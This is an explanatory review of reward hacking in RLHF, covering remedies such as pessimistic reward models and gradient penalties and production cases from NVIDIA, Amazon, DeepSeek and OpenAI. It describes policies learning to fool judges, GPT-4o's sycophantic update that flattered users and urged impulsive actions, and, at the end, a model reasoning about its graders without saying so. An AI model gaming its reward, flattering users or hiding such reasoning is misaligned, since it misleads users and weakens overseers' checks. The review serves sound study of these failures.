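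Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changed the reward model and left the optimiser alone. (They are a different group from Xu, Fu and colleagues.) After ordinary training, they fine-tuned the reward model to minimise

$$\big(\text{score of best-of-64 responses} - \text{score of reference responses}\big) + \beta \cdot \text{preference loss}$$

Best-of-64 sampling repeatedly selects the responses that the reward model currently scores highest, and the first term lowers their scores. The second term, in which $\beta$ is now the weight on the preference loss, counteracts this when the preference data support a high score. The resulting reward model should give high scores only where the data support them.

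They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts with PPO. A language model judged how often the summaries were better than those written by people:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model collapsed but the pessimistic one did not. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning removed many exploitable errors, and it shows that a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so on this task the KL penalty, a simple and familiar remedy, worked almost as well.

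The pessimistic reward model had a larger advantage in two other experiments. In best-of-64 sampling, the win rate rose from 32.0 per cent with the ordinary model to 39.2 per cent with the pessimistic one. The researchers also trained policies to write positive film reviews, using a classifier's estimate of positive sentiment as the true reward. The policy trained with the pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty scored 98.3 per cent, compared with 91.8 for PPO with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and 95.0 for DPO. Judging sentiment is a much narrower task than judging helpfulness, so the result may not carry over to general chat.

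A newer remedy needs no change to the reward model and no estimate of which responses are familiar. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks. If a judge accepts a wrong answer only because of some exact piece of formatting, a slight change to the answer loses the reward. A good answer should survive small changes. They therefore penalise steepness, by maximising

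$$J(\pi) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla J(\pi) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is now the average reward without a KL penalty, $\nabla J$ is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the method estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time at slightly altered parameters.

In one run, Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters on school maths, using a language-model judge that had access to the correct answers. The policy still learned to fool the judge. The gradient grew sharply when the true reward collapsed, and penalising the gradient prevented the collapse. They report that the gradient penalty also did better than a KL penalty in RLHF, as judged by GPT, and stopped policies from concentrating on answer format when a rule supplied the reward.

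Their theory links steepness to reward model error, but it assumes that responses vary continuously, and text is discrete. It also covers only errors that form sharp peaks in the reward. If a reward model consistently gives higher scores to longer or more flattering answers, the reward rises gradually across a broad range of responses, and they do not show that their method would keep a policy from exploiting this.

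## Reward model failures in production

A developer training a model for release has no gold reward model to check the reward model's scores against. The signs of trouble are a collapsed training run, falling benchmark scores or complaints from users, and each can have several causes. A useful test would be to show the overrated responses to the people, or the AI judge, whose comparisons trained the reward model. The reward model has failed to generalise if they reject the responses, but has correctly learned a bad target if they like them. Developers' public accounts rarely include such a test, so outsiders must infer the cause from other details. A policy can also get worse at one task because training on another changes the same parameters, even if every score was right.

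### Prompts that the reward model could not judge

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, then ran about 800 steps of GRPO against it without a KL penalty. They found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often destabilised training or made it collapse, and they attribute this to inaccurate or misleading rewards.

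Their solution was to train the policy only on prompts from the reward model's preference data. This removes most of the prompt shift, but the policy's responses still change during training. It also excludes new prompts, which helped in Li, Xu and Yu's simulations, although the new prompts there were of the same kind as the labelled ones.

NVIDIA also removed maths and competitive programming prompts, which later stages could score more reliably with answer checkers and test cases. In early experiments, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition fell by 2 per cent, or less than one of its 30 problems, when maths prompts were left in. The reward models' benchmark results did not indicate this small drop. The models NVIDIA built from Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, scored between 95.6 and 98.4 on the maths and code section of *RewardBench*.

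The policy still improved at maths and code. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter and less repetitive responses, which leave more of a limited token budget for useful reasoning. An improvement learned in one domain can therefore help a policy in another domain that its reward model did not score.

Scores on IFEval, which tests precise instruction following, got worse. One suggested reason is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with qualities people like, which can conflict with a strict rule such as a word limit. If so, the problem is what the reward model is trained to predict, since training with one that predicted labellers' preferences perfectly could still lower IFEval scores. Another suggested reason is overlap between the training prompts and IFEval's.

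NVIDIA's account doesn't quantify the collapses or report how accurately the reward model ranked responses to the unfamiliar prompts. The account is good evidence that prompt shift can ruin a training run, but it doesn't show how large the shift has to be.

Amazon had similar trouble with a smaller reward model. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar model with the highest pairwise accuracy on *RMGAP*, to train a policy with 106 billion parameters. They tried prompts from several sources:

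| Prompts | What happened |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, unfiltered | Coding and instruction following got noticeably worse |
| HelpSteer3, a more varied and complex set | Reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse |
| Instruction-following and agent tasks | The reward model could not reliably judge whether responses met complex constraints |
| HH-RLHF, filtered | Chat improved and other monitored scores moved by at most 1.3 points |

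The first failure may have had more to do with poor data than with the reward model, because removing examples with empty or broken responses made the dataset usable. The HelpSteer3 result is more informative because it suggests that a wide score gap between existing responses is a poor guide to how consistently a reward model will score new ones. Before training, Amazon used the reward model to score the existing responses in each dataset. On HelpSteer3, the chosen responses scored 6.7 points higher than the rejected ones on average, a wider gap than on HH-RLHF (4.2) or a set of Arena conversations (5.0). But the reward model struggled to score the policy's own responses to the HelpSteer3 prompts consistently.

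NVIDIA had used HelpSteer3 successfully, but with a reward model that was nine times as large and had been trained on that dataset. Either difference could explain the better result.

With the filtered HH-RLHF prompts, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. Although the reward model was competent on only a narrow range of prompts, it was still useful once Amazon had found prompts in that range.

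Chang and colleagues also explain that they used reinforcement learning with a reward model instead of DPO because they wanted the reward to act on the policy's own responses, not on a fixed preference dataset. This reason does not depend on the reward model generalising better than DPO's implicit reward.

### Small reward models and long answers

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7B policy. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers. With the 72B reward model, response lengths were much more stable and final accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3 per cent higher.

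If both reward models learned from the same preference data, the labels can't explain this difference. The smaller model relied more on style, while the larger one was better at judging quality. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models are harder to overoptimise. The 72B model may still have had a length bias, since any real preference for length among the labellers would affect both models.

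The researchers also tried to make the 7B reward model safer to use. They first changed how GRPO averages its loss, so that a long response no longer counted for more than a short one. They then limited extreme scores by standardising them within each group and squeezing them into the range from −1 to 1. All three runs below used a weak KL penalty, and the table shows the best checkpoint before each run collapsed.

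| Method | Training step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Then equal weight for each response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Then limited scores | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The last change allowed 400 more steps, but its benefit is doubtful. The Arena-Hard score rose by 2.1 points, while the style-corrected score fell by 0.8 and AIME by 2.0. Limiting the scores postponed the collapse but did not correct the reward model's preference for style over substance. With the 72B reward model and a different policy, training was stable without any of these measures, and the Arena-Hard score was slightly higher without them (91.0 against 90.0).

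For its next model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA switched to a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. It compares every pair of the 16 responses to a prompt, making 120 comparisons. The developers adjust the rewards to favour shorter responses of equal quality, and use a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.03$ to protect other abilities. They report that this RLHF stage has a negligible effect on instruction following.

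The generative judge is only part of the explanation. The stage also lasts about 30 steps, compared with about 800 before, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit any judge. When the developers also trained the policy on responses written without reasoning, instruction following again got much worse. Preference rewards also have an influence before these 30 steps, because *Nemotron-Cascade 2* first distils several teachers into the policy, including one already trained with RLHF.

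### Noise in a judge that knows the answer

A learned judge can score unreliably even when its target is right and its task is familiar. To train Rufus-Air to search the web, Amazon had a 32B language model compare each final answer with the correct one and score it from 0 to 1. The judge sometimes gave the same answer different scores.

Standard GRPO can magnify this noise, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that $k$ responses in a group of $G$ receive the same score and the others all receive the same lower score. Chang and colleagues point out that each of the $k$ responses then gets an advantage (the amount that determines how strongly training reinforces it) of

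$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

The size of the gap between the two scores does not affect the advantage. If one response out of 16 gets 0.1 by mistake and the other 15 get 0, its advantage is 3.75, the same as a fully correct answer would get if the other 15 were wrong.

Amazon therefore subtracted the group average but stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In two runs that differed only in this setting, the new version scored higher at every comparison on held-out questions (55.8 to 64.8, against 49.7 to 58.7). A more accurate judge would also help, but changing the optimiser reduced the damage on its own.

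### DeepSeek's limit on preference training

To train the helpfulness reward model used for R1, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that chosen and rejected responses were of similar length overall. This left 66,000 pairs, all from questions that did not require long reasoning.

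These precautions did not prevent reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. For the released model, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. It explains that using them for more steps may lead to reward hacking.

The limit seems to have worked. Over the whole final stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. Rule-based rewards for maths and code ran throughout that stage, so these gains can't be attributed to the 400 steps alone.

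DeepSeek attributes the reward hacking to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model, but its graph isn't enough evidence for that explanation. Codeforces problems have objective answers, so the graph shows that the policy got worse at programming. It doesn't show that the reward model overrated the chat responses, because training on chat may have displaced some programming skill. If the chat responses did get worse, the reward model may have misjudged unfamiliar text, or it may have accurately reproduced DeepSeek-V3's preferences. Independent ratings of chat responses from several points in the run would have helped to settle whether the reward model overrated them.

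Four hundred steps is not a general safety limit, because the amount a policy changes in one step depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the reward. NVIDIA ran 800 steps with its 72B reward model.

Developers also disagree about when in training to use preference rewards. Amazon runs RLHF last to minimise the time the policy spends training on a reward it can exploit. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA ran RLHF first because it shortened responses, which made the later stages more efficient. With this order, later training on verifiable rewards can also repair some of the damage from RLHF.

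### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

The best-known failure occurred in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

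The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI does not describe how it turned the ratings into a reward. Users never see the responses that a policy generates during training, so presumably a learned model predicted how users would rate them.

OpenAI's early assessment was that adding a reward based on user feedback, together with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A second reward can weaken the first one's influence even when the first is accurate. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the combined score, the honest response wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If it makes up 50%, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

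OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

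The A/B test is the strongest evidence about the type of failure. It was close to a held-out test of the new reward, with real users judging new responses, and the update passed. If the reward model had failed to generalise, those users would more likely have disliked the responses. The reward model probably learned correctly what users approve of in the moment, but this was a bad target. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

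This conclusion is uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the feedback reward. The company changed several things at once and has not published a version of the update without that reward. But if the conclusion is right, more ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try updates early. These measures check the finished policy, so they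 make OpenAI more likely to catch a bad training target but do not by themselves improve the target.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A year later, OpenAI found that a reward had led its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1's launch.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

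OpenAI does not say what kind of judge produced this reward, but playfulness is hard to score with a fixed rule, so the judge was probably learned. It seems to have used creature words as a shortcut for identifying playful writing. Each score may have been defensible, since one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. The fault was repetition across thousands of conversations, which a judge cannot detect if it scores one response at a time, so labelling more individual responses might not have exposed it.

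The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. This spread required only the policy to generalise, not the reward model. OpenAI also found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. A habit encouraged by one reward can therefore reach a later model through responses reused as training data, even after the developer has removed the reward.

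OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit even more strongly than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex, its coding tool.

### Policies that reason about their graders

In each of these failures, reinforcement learning made responses more likely because they had earned high rewards. The policy didn't need to understand how it was being scored. Newer models, however, may be able to look for a judge's errors on purpose.

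Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the underlying model reasons about being graded at significant rates and does not always put this reasoning into words. This makes reading the model's written reasoning, a common safeguard, less dependable, because a developer who relies on it alone could miss an attempt to please the grader. The finding is not evidence that the model has exploited a learned reward model.
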